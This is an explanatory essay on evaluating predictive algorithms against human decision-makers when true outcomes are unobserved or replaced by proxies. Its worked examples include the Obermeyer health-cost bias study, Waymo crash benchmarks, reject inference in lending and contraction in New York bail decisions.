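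In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm ranked patients by predicted medical costs, on the assumption that patients with the greatest needs would cost the most. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059.

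But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to getting care and to mistrust and discrimination once patients reach a doctor. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the program, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers simulated swapping healthier white patients above this threshold for sicker Black patients below it until patients at the threshold were equally sick. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

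Predicting cost was normal practice, and the Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted it. An algorithm could score well on that test only by reproducing the racial gap in spending.

To see how much the choice of outcome mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms that differed only in what they predicted: total costs, costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. Each did reasonably well at finding patients who scored high on the other two outcomes. But the highest-risk 3% of patients were 14.1% Black under the total cost algorithm and 26.7% Black under the chronic conditions algorithm.

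Doctors made most of the enrollment decisions, after seeing information about patients whose scores were above the 55th percentile. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have made the group 18.3% Black, a difference that could easily be chance. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made it 29.2% Black. So the doctors barely corrected the algorithm's bias, and an algorithm that predicted chronic conditions would have reduced it much more. An evaluator who scored everyone on future costs would have reached a different verdict and marked doctors down for enrolling sick patients who cost little.

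The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because the program is meant to help patients and the sickest may not be the ones it helps most. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method for choosing among the available outcomes. With a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data, AEquity could identify the least biased of the three outcomes.

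*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes five problems like these. Y\* is the outcome that people care about but cannot observe, such as medical need, and Y is the proxy in the data, such as cost. Which problems can arise depends on whether the decision can change the outcome. If it can't, as when someone counts the objects in a picture, the only one of the five that can arise is a gap between Y and Y\*. If it can, as with a loan or a medical treatment, all five can arise.

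| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The proxy differs systematically from the outcome that matters | Re-arrest stands in for reoffending |
| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcomes in the data | Tutoring saves a struggling student, who then looks like a low risk |
| Selective labels | The data show the outcome of only one of the possible decisions | Nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid |
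| Selection bias | Past decisions left some groups over- or underrepresented | Judges released few people from one district, so the data say little about it |
| Confounding | Unrecorded information affected both the decision and the outcome | Doctors treat the patients who look sickest at the bedside |

Laboratory experiments on people working with AI often use tasks such as counting objects or judging the nutritional content of food. These tasks don't have the last four problems, so a fair result in the laboratory may not hold in a court or a hospital.

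Guerdan and colleagues also separate measurement, in which developers choose the proxy, from prediction, in which they train a model to predict it. Developers tend to merge these steps. Testing the model on fresh data checks only the prediction step, because no dataset contains Y\*. A high AUC is evidence only that the model predicts the proxy well.

Researchers can check the measurement step by testing whether a model trained on one proxy also predicts other proxies that experts consider reasonable. They can also calculate how wrong the proxy would have to be before their conclusion changed. The Oracle Test, a thought experiment from Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, needs no data. Researchers imagine that a model predicts the proxy perfectly and consider what concerns would remain. For example, a model that predicted medical costs perfectly would still pass over sick people who get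 little care.

### When more data makes a score worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a model more information can hurt when the model predicts a proxy for the outcome of interest. Developers often assume that extra information is harmless because training will ignore whatever is useless.

Imagine two people with three previous arrests each. Police make an arrest for 30% of offenses in the first person's neighborhood and 10% in the second's, so the first has probably committed about 10 offenses and the second about 30. If both move halfway toward an average of 20 over the next few years, the first will commit 15 offenses and the second 25. The first can then expect 4.5 arrests and the second 2.5. A model that uses neighborhood will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, who commits fewer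 crimes. A model that uses only past arrests will rate them as equal, which is closer to the truth about their crimes.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that dropping a predictor reduces a model's average squared error on the true outcome if, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, the predictor goes up with the proxy but down with the true outcome, or the reverse. The proof assumes that the model's prediction is linear in that predictor. If the proxy is just the true outcome plus random noise, the usual advice to include more information holds.

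They tested the idea on a version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data. One model predicted medical costs from 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, and another used only the 128 inputs that described current health. At every program size, the smaller model enrolled more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also enrolled more Black patients.

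Their evidence on crime is weaker because nobody has a full record of who reoffends. Using 25,918 felony cases from a large US county, they had to simulate future offending under different assumptions. The model without neighborhood did better when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and arrest record. The model with neighborhood did better when they assumed that those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The arrest data are compatible with both assumptions.

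This also affects comparisons with people. If the first assumption is right, a judge who ignores neighborhood may score worse than the larger model on re-arrests but better on crimes.

### What counts as the right answer

Although a patient usually either has a disease or does not, researchers scoring diagnoses still need a reference standard, the source they treat as the truth. Expert panels, biopsies and follow-up each have weaknesses that can favor either the human or the automated system.

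A panel can judge every case, including the healthy ones, at a modest cost. But if its members look at the same scan as the person they are scoring, they may make the same mistakes. Suppose a panel mislabels 5% of scans. A doctor who is right about every scan will score 95%, while a system that has learned to imitate the panel can score 100%. Petersen, Holm and colleagues warn in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023) that researchers can't detect systematic errors in training labels if the test labels contain the same errors. Their examples include racial bias in pain assessment and doctors' failure to diagnose a disease of the heart's small blood vessels that seems to affect mainly women.

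Random errors in the reference standard distort a comparison less. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, a reader who is right 90% of the time scores 82%, and one who is right 80% of the time scores 74%. Both look worse than they are, and the gap narrows from 10 points to 8, but the better reader still scores higher.

The panel's working conditions matter too. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) distinguish the diagnoses radiologists make in the moment from the judgments they would reach on reflection. Developers who train a system on in-the-moment diagnoses often hope it will match the reflective judgments. Scoring the system against ordinary clinical reports hides the difference, while scoring it against a panel that had plenty of time may reveal it.

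A biopsy provides evidence that does not depend on the scan, but a pathologist still has to interpret the tissue. Under this standard, whoever flagged a slow-growing tumor gets credit for it, even if it would never have harmed the patient. Doctors also can't justify taking tissue from thousands of people who seem healthy.

Researchers can follow patients for a year or more to see who turns out to have the disease, which is why screening trials count cancers found between screenings. Follow-up can reveal cancers that the radiologist and the system both missed. But some tumors will have started growing after the scan, some patients will have moved away, and some slow cancers will not have become apparent yet.

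If doctors verify only the flagged cases, the result can favor whoever did the flagging, which is called verification bias. Suppose 100 women in a screening program have cancer. The radiologist flags 70 of them and the system flags 80, including 60 that the radiologist also flagged.

| Sensitivity | Radiologist | System |
|---|---|---|
| Measured against all 100 cancers | 70% | 80% |
| Biopsies only for women the radiologist flagged (70 known cancers) | 100% | 86% |
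| Biopsies for women whom either one flagged (90 known cancers) | 78% | 89% |

Old clinical records usually resemble the second row, because the clinic acted on the radiologist's opinion alone. The radiologist seems to miss nothing, and the 20 cancers that only the system found look like false alarms. If a clinic had instead used the system to decide whom to biopsy, the system would have the perfect score.

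In the third row, both scores are too high because nobody knows about the ten cancers that both sides missed. But both are too high by the same factor, so the comparison between them is correct. Researchers can therefore find out which side catches more cancers without giving everyone a biopsy, as long as they biopsy every woman whom either side flags, including some whom the radiologist considered healthy.

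### Crashes that nobody reports

Sometimes the system's errors and the humans' errors come from different records. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. By June 2026, the cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

US rules require Waymo to report any contact that causes damage or injury, even a scratch. In 41% of its reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Data on human drivers come mostly from police reports, and people often don't call the police after a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. For crashes that only damage property, Waymo quotes the regulator's estimate as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. Comparing simple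 counts of all crashes would therefore make Waymo's cars look much worse than they are.

Waymo's main comparison uses only more serious crashes, which both sets of records capture better than minor damage. It counts these crashes regardless of fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Adjusted for unreported crashes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | Yes |
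| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | No |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | No |

If police hear about only 68% of injury crashes, researchers can estimate the true number by dividing the police count by 0.68. Without this correction, Waymo's human benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and its cars would have 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers instead of 82% fewer. The cars have fewer injury crashes either way, although Waymo cautions that a national estimate may not fit each city. The other two benchmarks are not corrected for unreported crashes, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

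Waymo also matches the type of road and the location. Its human benchmark covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, so Waymo's researchers weight the human crash rate in each part of a city by the share of miles that Waymo drives there.

Suppose human drivers have 8 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3.5. If a taxi company does three quarters of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 6.5. If the company has 5 crashes per million miles, it looks worse than the average driver but is safer than people driving in the same places.

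The human and automated rates should also count the same thing. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's rate counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so it should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would understate the human rate by about 40%.

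Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust the human benchmark for time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. If its taxis do more of their driving at night than other cars do, the benchmark is too low and understates Waymo's advantage. The count of serious-injury crashes could instead overstate that advantage. Waymo includes a crash only if a police report confirms the severity, and it lists the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Its total is only about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers, so a few missing reports would noticeably change the percentage reduction.

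The benchmark is also an average of everyone on the road, including drunk and distracted drivers. This average is useful for estimating what happens when Waymo's cars replace ordinary driving, but not for comparing them with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo has compared its cars' ability to avoid collisions with a model of such a driver, but it can't calculate a crash rate for real ones because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers, the people whose jobs these cars would take, are not publicly available.

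## Outcomes that past decisions leave unseen

A refused loan applicant never gets the chance to repay or default, so there is no outcome to record. Unreported crashes, by contrast, did happen, and researchers can estimate how many there were. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) coined the term "selective labels" for gaps like the one in the loan data. In machine learning, a label is a recorded outcome. In the paper's bail example, a court knows the outcomes only of people whom judges chose to release, who are not a random sample of everyone arrested.

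Verification bias is a closely related problem that arises when doctors test only the flagged cases to confirm the diagnosis. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart attacks and related conditions from heart tracings, points out that whether a patient gets a definitive test depends on the patient's characteristics, the doctor's judgment and the hospital's resources.

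D'Amour ran into selective labels as a graduate student, while advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for very small loans. The company could look up whether people had repaid if a loan officer had approved them, but it had no repayment records for people an officer had refused. Such records can show whether a model is right to refuse people the staff approved, but not whether it is right to approve people the staff refused. This is a problem for a lender that wants a model to find good borrowers among the people it now refuses.

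### A thousand applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans. Loan officers approve 600 of them, and 60 of these borrowers default, a rate of 10%. A vendor runs its model on the same applications, and it also approves 600 people, but not quite the same ones.

| | Applicants | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Officers and model both approve | 500 | 40 |
| Only the officers approve | 100 | 20 |
| Only the model approves | 100 | unknown |
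| Both refuse | 300 | unknown |

The vendor looks up everyone the model approved who has a repayment record. Of these 500 people, 40 defaulted, so the vendor advertises a default rate of 8%, compared with 10% for the officers. But the model would also lend to 100 people the officers turned away. If *x* of them would default, the model's actual default rate is (40 + *x*) / 600.

| Defaults among the 100 added applicants | Model's default rate | Compared with the officers' 10% |
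|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | Better |
| 8 | 8.0% | Better (the vendor's claim) |
| 20 | 10.0% | Tied |
| 100 | 23.3% | Worse |

The vendor's figure is correct only if the people the officers rejected would default at the same rate as those whom both the officers and the model approved. Based on the records, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.7% to 23.3%.

The tie comes at 20 because the model replaces 100 of the officers' borrowers, 20 of whom defaulted, with 100 other people. It does better than the officers only if fewer than 20 of the newcomers would default. Each default beyond 20 adds one false negative and one false positive to the model's totals relative to the officers', because the model approves one more person who defaults and one fewer who repays. The loss weight *w* does not affect this break-even point because the model and the officers approve the same number of people.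 If the model approved more, the break-even point would depend on *w*.

If the model dropped the same 100 borrowers and added nobody, its default rate would be 8%, and the lender could confirm this from its own files. But the model would also turn away 80 people who repaid.

Whether the newcomers fall above or below 20 is hard to guess. The officers refused all of them, so if the officers have any skill, these people are riskier than the average approved customer, who has a 10% chance of default. But the model picked them as the safest of the 400 people the officers refused. Researchers can report the whole range, which here is too wide to answer the question, or look for more information. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, uses differences between lenient and strict decision-makers. More often, lenders and researchers make an assumption about the people who were refused.

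### Borrowing outcomes from similar applicants

Analysts usually assume that refused applicants would have behaved like approved applicants with similar records. Suppose the 100 newcomers have the same recorded income, job and credit history as 200 people whom both the officers and the model approved. If 20 of those 200 defaulted, an analyst can fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that 10% of the newcomers would default too. That adds 10 defaults and makes the model's default rate 50 in 600, or 8.3%. The credit industry calls this kind of estimate reject inference.

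Reweighting reaches the same answer without inventing any outcomes. Of the 300 applicants with this profile, the officers approved 200, so each approved borrower stands in for 1.5 applicants. Their 20 defaults count as 30. The other 300 people whom both sides approved had 20 defaults, so the total is again 50 in 600. In general, an analyst gives each approved case the weight

weight = 1 ÷ probability that the officers approve someone with these records

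Both methods need the missing outcomes to be what statisticians call missing at random. Among applicants with the same records, the officers' decision must have no connection with who would repay:

P(approved | records, outcome) = P(approved | records)

This is plausible if a lender follows a scorecard (a model that turns an application into a risk score) and considers nothing else. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways it can fail. For example, staff may overrule the scorecard because of a court judgment that isn't in the model's data. A lender's old decisions may also have depended on facts that a new model can't use, perhaps because of a new privacy law.

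Loan officers who talk to applicants often learn things that nobody records. Suppose the officers in the example asked all 300 people with this profile about their other debts and refused the 100 who gave worrying answers. If 30 of those 100 would default, the model's actual default rate is 70 in 600, or 11.7%, which is worse than the officers' rate. Filling in and reweighting still produce 8.3%, because the approved and refused applicants with this profile look identical in the records. The more skillfully officers use unrecorded information, the more these methods underestimate the default rate of the model that would replace them.

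Refused applicants are probably riskier than approved ones who look similar, and analysts can allow for this with a technique called parceling. They sort the refused applicants into bands by risk score and assume that each band defaults at some multiple of the rate among approved people in the same band. The multiple is hard to choose. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) tried 1, 2 and 3 in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*. In the invented example, these would give the model default rates of 8.3%, 10% and 11.7%, so the analyst's choice would determine whether the model wins, ties or loses.

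*An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020), a review of software for building scorecards, calls the practical benefit of reject inference questionable. When the missing outcomes depend on unrecorded information, which the review considers the most relevant case, any correction relies entirely on expert judgment, and lenders can't test whether it is appropriate.

### Applicants whom officers always refuse

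Reweighting can also fail even when the records contain everything the officers knew. Suppose 40 of the 100 newcomers have a recent bankruptcy, and the officers never lend to applicants with one. Those 40 have zero probability of approval, so their weight, one divided by that probability, is undefined. There are no approved applicants with a recent bankruptcy to represent the refused ones.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that experts' decisions often leave no observed outcomes for some kinds of case. Standard corrections require every kind of case to have some chance of its outcome being observed, an assumption statisticians call positivity or overlap. But experts are most consistent about the cases they find easiest, so some of those cases may never have an observed outcome. In New Hampshire, for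 instance, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A model trained on released defendants will still produce a risk score for a murder suspect, but only by extrapolating from people accused of other crimes.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact answers about how well an algorithm could do, but this requires both that outcomes are missing at random and that there is strict overlap. When a judge may have used information beyond the records, the paper derives only ranges.

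In the lending example, suppose the officers had no unrecorded information and the 60 newcomers without a bankruptcy would default at 10%, like the approved people they resemble, adding 6 defaults. The 40 bankrupt applicants could add 0 to 40 more, so the model's default rate is between 7.7% and 14.3%. This range is less than half as wide as before, but it still includes the officers' 10%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using agreement among experts to fill in the missing outcomes. If experts almost always make the same decision about a certain kind of case, the method assumes that the decision is right. The researchers tested this on records from a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. The outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from the home within two years. Call workers decide which reports to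 investigate, and the county learns the outcome only for those reports.

The researchers first trained a model to predict the call workers' decisions, which were recorded for every referral. They then took the referrals with less than a 5% chance of investigation and assumed that none would have led to a removal. They trained a second model on these cases and on the investigated cases with their real outcomes. This made little difference to overall performance on the real data, probably because the workers rejected few kinds of report so consistently. In a partly simulated version of the data with many more confident rejections, the model trained only on investigated cases performed poorly in places, and the researchers could see this only when they included the rejected cases in the test.

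Usually only one expert looks at each case, so apparent agreement may come from a single person with fixed habits. A night-shift worker, for example, might handle most calls of a certain type and reject them all. A later version, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021), estimates how much each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted for slightly more. It treats a prediction as reflecting real agreement only if the prediction does not depend on one or a few workers.

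Even when officers really do agree, they may be wrong. If every officer refuses applicants from a certain neighborhood out of prejudice, or because of a company policy, the method records all those applicants as bad risks and trains the model to refuse them. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that nobody can test for this using only records of the decisions, so the choice to trust the experts has to rest on knowledge of the field. The method gives some protection against milder prejudice, because it does not count officers as agreeing if they refuse one group more often than others but still approve a tenth of its members. It neither reduces nor worsens the problem of unrecorded information.

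Expert agreement is therefore more useful for training a model than for comparing it with the experts, since filling in missing outcomes with the experts' opinions assumes that they were right wherever they agreed. In the example, the officers always refuse bankrupt applicants, so the method would count all 40 as defaulters. The model's estimated default rate would then be 14.3%, the top of the range and higher than the officers' rate. But the model's actual rate would be lower than the officers' if fewer than 14 of the 40 defaulted.

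### Asking experts directly

The problem is extreme for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. If doctors expect no recovery and withdraw life support, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether the patient would have woken up. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 such patients in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. For 1,429 of them (57%), the outcome under continued treatment is unknown because doctors limited treatment or another event, such as multiple organ failure, cut it short.

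Earlier developers often counted all deaths after doctors withdrew treatment as failures to recover. Models trained this way largely learn to recognize which patients doctors used to give up on. Doctors who rely on a model's prediction that a patient will not recover may withdraw treatment, and the patient's death would then seem to confirm the prediction.

Shen and colleagues instead used the opinions of three to five experts per unknown case, who had read a summary and estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving the hospital alive if treatment had continued. The researchers treated these estimates as evidence of what experts believe and scored models separately on the known and unknown cases. Models that ranked the known cases about equally well could give very different probabilities for the unknown ones. When the researchers trained their own model to agree more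 closely with the experts on the unknown cases, it generally became less accurate on the known ones.

It is hard to say which model is better, since the experts may share the pessimism that led their colleagues to stop treatment. But the separate scores at least show that the models disagree. If a developer reported only the cases with known outcomes, the two models would look equal even though they would give a family quite different advice.

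### Loans granted without scoring

Researchers can check guesses about unseen outcomes only if somebody has recorded outcomes for cases that the usual decision-maker didn't decide. Monedo, an online lender formerly called Kreditech, did this with small loans in Spain. It normally used a scorecard to approve or refuse applicants, but it gave loans to 1,967 people without scoring them. This group included people the scorecard would have refused, so it resembled the whole population of applicants.

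Kozodoi and colleagues, several of whom worked for the lender, compared this group with 39,579 applicants whom the scorecard had accepted. They counted a loan as bad if the borrower fell at least three months behind. By that measure, 39% of the accepted loans and 66% of the loans in the random sample were bad.

The gap between accepted and refused applicants must have been larger still, because the random sample contains both. The lender historically approved between 20% and 40% of applicants, so for the whole pool to have a bad rate of 66%, the rate among refused applicants must have been around 73% to 84%, about twice the rate among accepted ones. If refused applicants in the invented example were also twice as risky as approved ones, 20 of the 100 newcomers would default and the model would tie with the officers. The model might still do better, since it selected the refused applicants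 who looked safest.

In their 2019 study, Kozodoi and colleagues used the same lender's data to measure how misleading a test on accepted loans can be. They trained a scorecard on accepted loans and looked at the 30% of people it rated safest. When they tested it on other accepted loans, about 15.6% of this group defaulted, compared with 20.6% in the random sample. A lender relying on the usual test would have expected about a quarter fewer defaults than it got.

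The usual test understated the model's ability to rank people, with an AUC of 0.73 on accepted loans and 0.80 on the random sample. The old scorecard had already removed the most obvious bad risks, and those who remained were harder to tell apart. Since selective labels do not make a model look better on every measure, it would be wrong to correct for them by marking every result down a little.

Tests on accepted loans were also a poor way to choose between models. Kozodoi and colleagues ranked 28 variants of one method by AUC on accepted loans and then by AUC on the random sample, and the correlation between the two rankings was almost exactly zero. They also trained a model after labeling every refused applicant as a bad risk. On accepted loans, it did slightly better than a model that ignored refused applicants, so a lender relying on that test would have chosen it. On the random sample,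 its AUC was only 0.68, compared with 0.80 for the other model.

### Scoring the refused applicants too

In the 2024 paper, Kozodoi and colleagues propose Bayesian evaluation, a way to estimate performance without a random sample. The lender gives each refused applicant a probability of default, usually the score that led to the refusal. A computer then randomly assigns each of them a default or a repayment according to that probability and scores the new model on accepted and refused applicants together. It repeats this many times and averages the results. If the old scores gave each of the 100 newcomers in the example a 15% chance of default, the model's estimated default rate would average 55 in 600, or 9.2%.

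The random sample allowed the researchers to measure how far each method's estimates were from the truth:

| Typical error in estimating | Accepted loans only | Reweighting | Bayesian evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad rate among the people a model would approve | 3.6 points | 3.2 points | 1.3 points |
| AUC | 0.123 | 0.128 | 0.011 |

Bayesian evaluation removed nearly two thirds of the error in the bad rate and about nine tenths of the error in AUC. Reweighting was no better overall than ignoring the refused applicants. It can give some accepted loans more weight, but it can't add examples of the kinds of applicants the lender never accepted.

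The problem was much larger in simulations where everyone's true outcome was known. Testing on accepted loans gave an estimated bad rate of about 1.4%, when the true rate was about 21%. Bayesian evaluation cut the average error by a little more than half, which still left a sizable error.

Kozodoi and colleagues valued the better estimates by imagining a lender that used each method to decide what share of applicants to approve. Bayesian evaluation led to better choices, worth up to 5.67 cents more per dollar lent. Assuming an average loan of $375 and a loss of half the money on each default, they put the gain at $29.27 a loan, or about 8%. These figures are hard to reconcile, since 5.67% of $375 is only about $21. They also rest on loan sizes and interest rates from US consumer loan statistics, so they are better read as a sign of a substantial gain than as a forecast.

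Using refused applicants to train a better model was worth far less. The researchers' own reject inference method labels only the refused applicants whose outcomes can be predicted with fair confidence. It lowered the bad rate among approved applicants from 23.9% to 22.1%, a gain of $2.97 per loan. Most of the older methods they tried did no better than ignoring refused applicants, or did worse.

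These results may apply less well to a comparison with loan officers, because Monedo's approvals were fully automated and the reasons for its refusals were therefore mostly in its data. When the researchers simulated staff overruling the scorecard using information that the model lacks, Bayesian evaluation became less accurate but was still closer to the truth than the alternatives they tested. A lender whose officers decide by judgment may have no old scores to start from, and would have to build them from approved loans. Those scores would leave out whatever the officers knew about the people they refused.

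### What a random sample costs

A lender with a random sample needs none of these assumptions, but few lenders have one. Kozodoi and colleagues explain that collecting one means lending to people the lender would normally refuse as too risky. If Monedo had made the 1,967 loans in its sample to applicants who passed its scorecard, about 530 fewer would have gone bad. Under the loan terms assumed in the researchers' profit estimate, a default costs about $220 more than a repayment, so the sample would have cost roughly $117,000. A company that makes tens of thousands of loans may be able to afford that, but the cost rises with the size of the loan. With loans of $17,100, the US average for personal loans that Kozodoi and colleagues cite, the same number of extra defaults would cost about $5 million. Borrowers who default on these loans are also left with debt and damaged credit records.

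Some lenders could instead buy credit bureau data, which may show how refused applicants handled their other debts. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that this is unrealistic for some institutions. The data may not help much either. When Kozodoi and colleagues used bureau scores to label Monedo's refused applicants, the resulting model approved more bad loans than one that ignored those applicants. Even Bayesian evaluation requires a lender to keep data about people it turned away, which raises privacy questions.

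A lender that only wants to know whether a model would beat its officers can spend less, because it needs outcomes only for the people the model would add. In the example, it could lend to a random 50 of the 100 newcomers. If their true default rate were 20%, about 10 would default, giving the lender a direct but rough estimate of the rate missing from its comparison. Researchers have also run a randomized experiment in auto lending. Courts have much less freedom to experiment, since a judge can hardly release a random sample of people accused of violent crimes to see what they do.

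## Using lenient and strict decision-makers to recover missing outcomes

Courts can learn something similar without an experiment because their staffing rota works a little like one. Bail cases usually go to whichever judge is on duty, and some judges release far more people than others. Some defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed are therefore released by a lenient one, and the court records what they do next. Lakkaraju and colleagues used these differences in *The Selective Labels Problem* to develop contraction, a way to compare a model with human decision-makers without filling in missing outcomes.

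### Contraction with small numbers

Suppose a court's rota sends 100 defendants to a lenient judge and another 100 to a strict judge. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of them miss their court dates. The strict judge releases 80, and 15 miss theirs. A researcher wants to know whether an algorithm would choose better than the strict judge.

The researcher uses the algorithm to rank the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by predicted risk and hypothetically detains the ten riskiest. That leaves 80 people, as many as the strict judge released. The court knows how all 80 behaved because the lenient judge released them. If six of the ten riskiest missed court, 12 missed dates remain among the 80.

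| | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Lenient judge, then the algorithm detains 10 more | 80 | 12 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 15 |

The algorithm's decisions lead to 12 missed court dates, and the strict judge's lead to 15. Both detain 20 people out of 100, so the algorithm does better however missed dates are weighed against detentions. But the algorithm chose only ten of its 20 detentions. The lenient judge chose the other ten, and those detentions can't be changed because nobody knows what the people would have done if released. Contraction therefore tests an algorithm that adds to a lenient judge's detentions, not one that decides by itself.

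The comparison is fair only if the two judges received similar defendants. If the lenient judge worked mornings, when the police brought in mostly shoplifters, that judge's caseload would have been safer from the start. Researchers can check whether the defendants' recorded characteristics are similar, but not their unrecorded ones.

The lenient judge must also be no better than the strict one at using unrecorded information. Suppose 24 people in each caseload would miss court if released. The table then implies that six of them were among the ten people the lenient judge detained. A lenient judge who was very good at reading people might have detained ten who would all have missed court, leaving only 14 among the 90 released. The researcher could then choose ten more to detain by lottery and still expect only about 12 missed dates among the remaining 80, fewer than the strict judge's 15.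 An algorithm no better than a lottery would seem to beat the strict judge, because the lenient judge's skill would be counted as the algorithm's. If the lenient judge is less skilled than the strict one, the algorithm looks worse than it is.

Even when both assumptions hold, researchers can test only rules stricter than the most lenient judge. To evaluate a rule that releases 95 people, they would need outcomes for at least five whom the lenient judge jailed. This is a problem for reformers who want to release more people than any judge does now.

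### The New York bail study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied contraction to New York City's bail hearings in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017 working paper, published 2018). They had records of 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013 who went before a judge for a bail decision. They trained an algorithm on part of this data to predict, from the current charge, criminal record and age, whether a defendant would miss court, the only risk that New York judges may consider. They then tested it on 110,938 other cases. For convenience, the researchers call missing court "crime", so their widely quoted estimate of a 24.8% cut in crime refers to missed court dates.

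The judges released 73.6% of all defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed court. The algorithm predicted a 62.6% chance of missing court for the 1% of defendants it rated riskiest, yet judges released 48.5% of them. Of those released, 56.3% missed court and 62.7% were re-arrested.

These releases may have been deliberate, since a judge could know that someone is likely to miss court and still think jail is worse. Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in leniency to distinguish such choices from mistakes. If judges rank defendants well and differ only in how much risk they accept, a stricter judge should detain the riskiest of the people a lenient judge would release.

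The study compared judges who worked in the same courthouse on the same day of the week in the same month, keeping only groups with at least five judges. It divided the judges in each group into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The second fifth could have made all its extra detentions among the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third of the extra detentions involved those defendants, and the rest came from every level of risk.

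The researchers then used contraction to measure what this cost. Every row of the table starts from the decisions of the most lenient fifth.

| | Extra detentions (percentage points) | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth | 6.6 | 9.9% |
| Algorithm, same extra detentions | 6.6 | 20.1% |
| Algorithm, same fall in missed dates | 2.8 | 9.9% |
| All four stricter fifths, on average | 13.0 | 18.7% |
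| Algorithm, same extra detentions | 13.0 | 32.9% |
| Algorithm, same fall in missed dates | 6.3 | 18.7% |

These figures depend on the assumption that the most lenient judges had no special skill, which Kleinberg and colleagues tested in two ways. First, they trained a model only on people whom the most lenient judges had released and used it to predict how often people released by stricter judges would miss court. The predictions were about right, but they would have been too low if the lenient judges had been screening out people who were risky in ways the records don't show. Second, they looked at judges whose own release rate varied from one courthouse or month to another, and found no sign that defendants did better than their records predicted when a judge was more lenient. Neither test can rule out a small difference in skill, but only a large one could explain the gap between 20.1%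 and 9.9%.

They also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behavior. The model had only the recorded facts, so it amounted to an average judge who had never seen the defendant. Missed court dates fell by 13.4% when the model chose the extra detentions, compared with 9.9% when the second most lenient judges chose them. What the judges noticed in the courtroom seems, on average, to have made their choices worse.

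### Where the headline figures come from

The New York study is best known for finding that the algorithm could either reduce missed court dates by 24.7% or reduce the share of defendants jailed from 26.4% to 15.4%. These results come from a simulation, not from contraction. In the simulation, the algorithm ranks every defendant and decides whom to release. It releases some people whom the judges jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues filled in their outcomes using those of released defendants with similar records.

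Unrecorded information can make such estimates too optimistic, as it can with refused loan applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of gang tattoos, which judges can see but which don't appear in the records.

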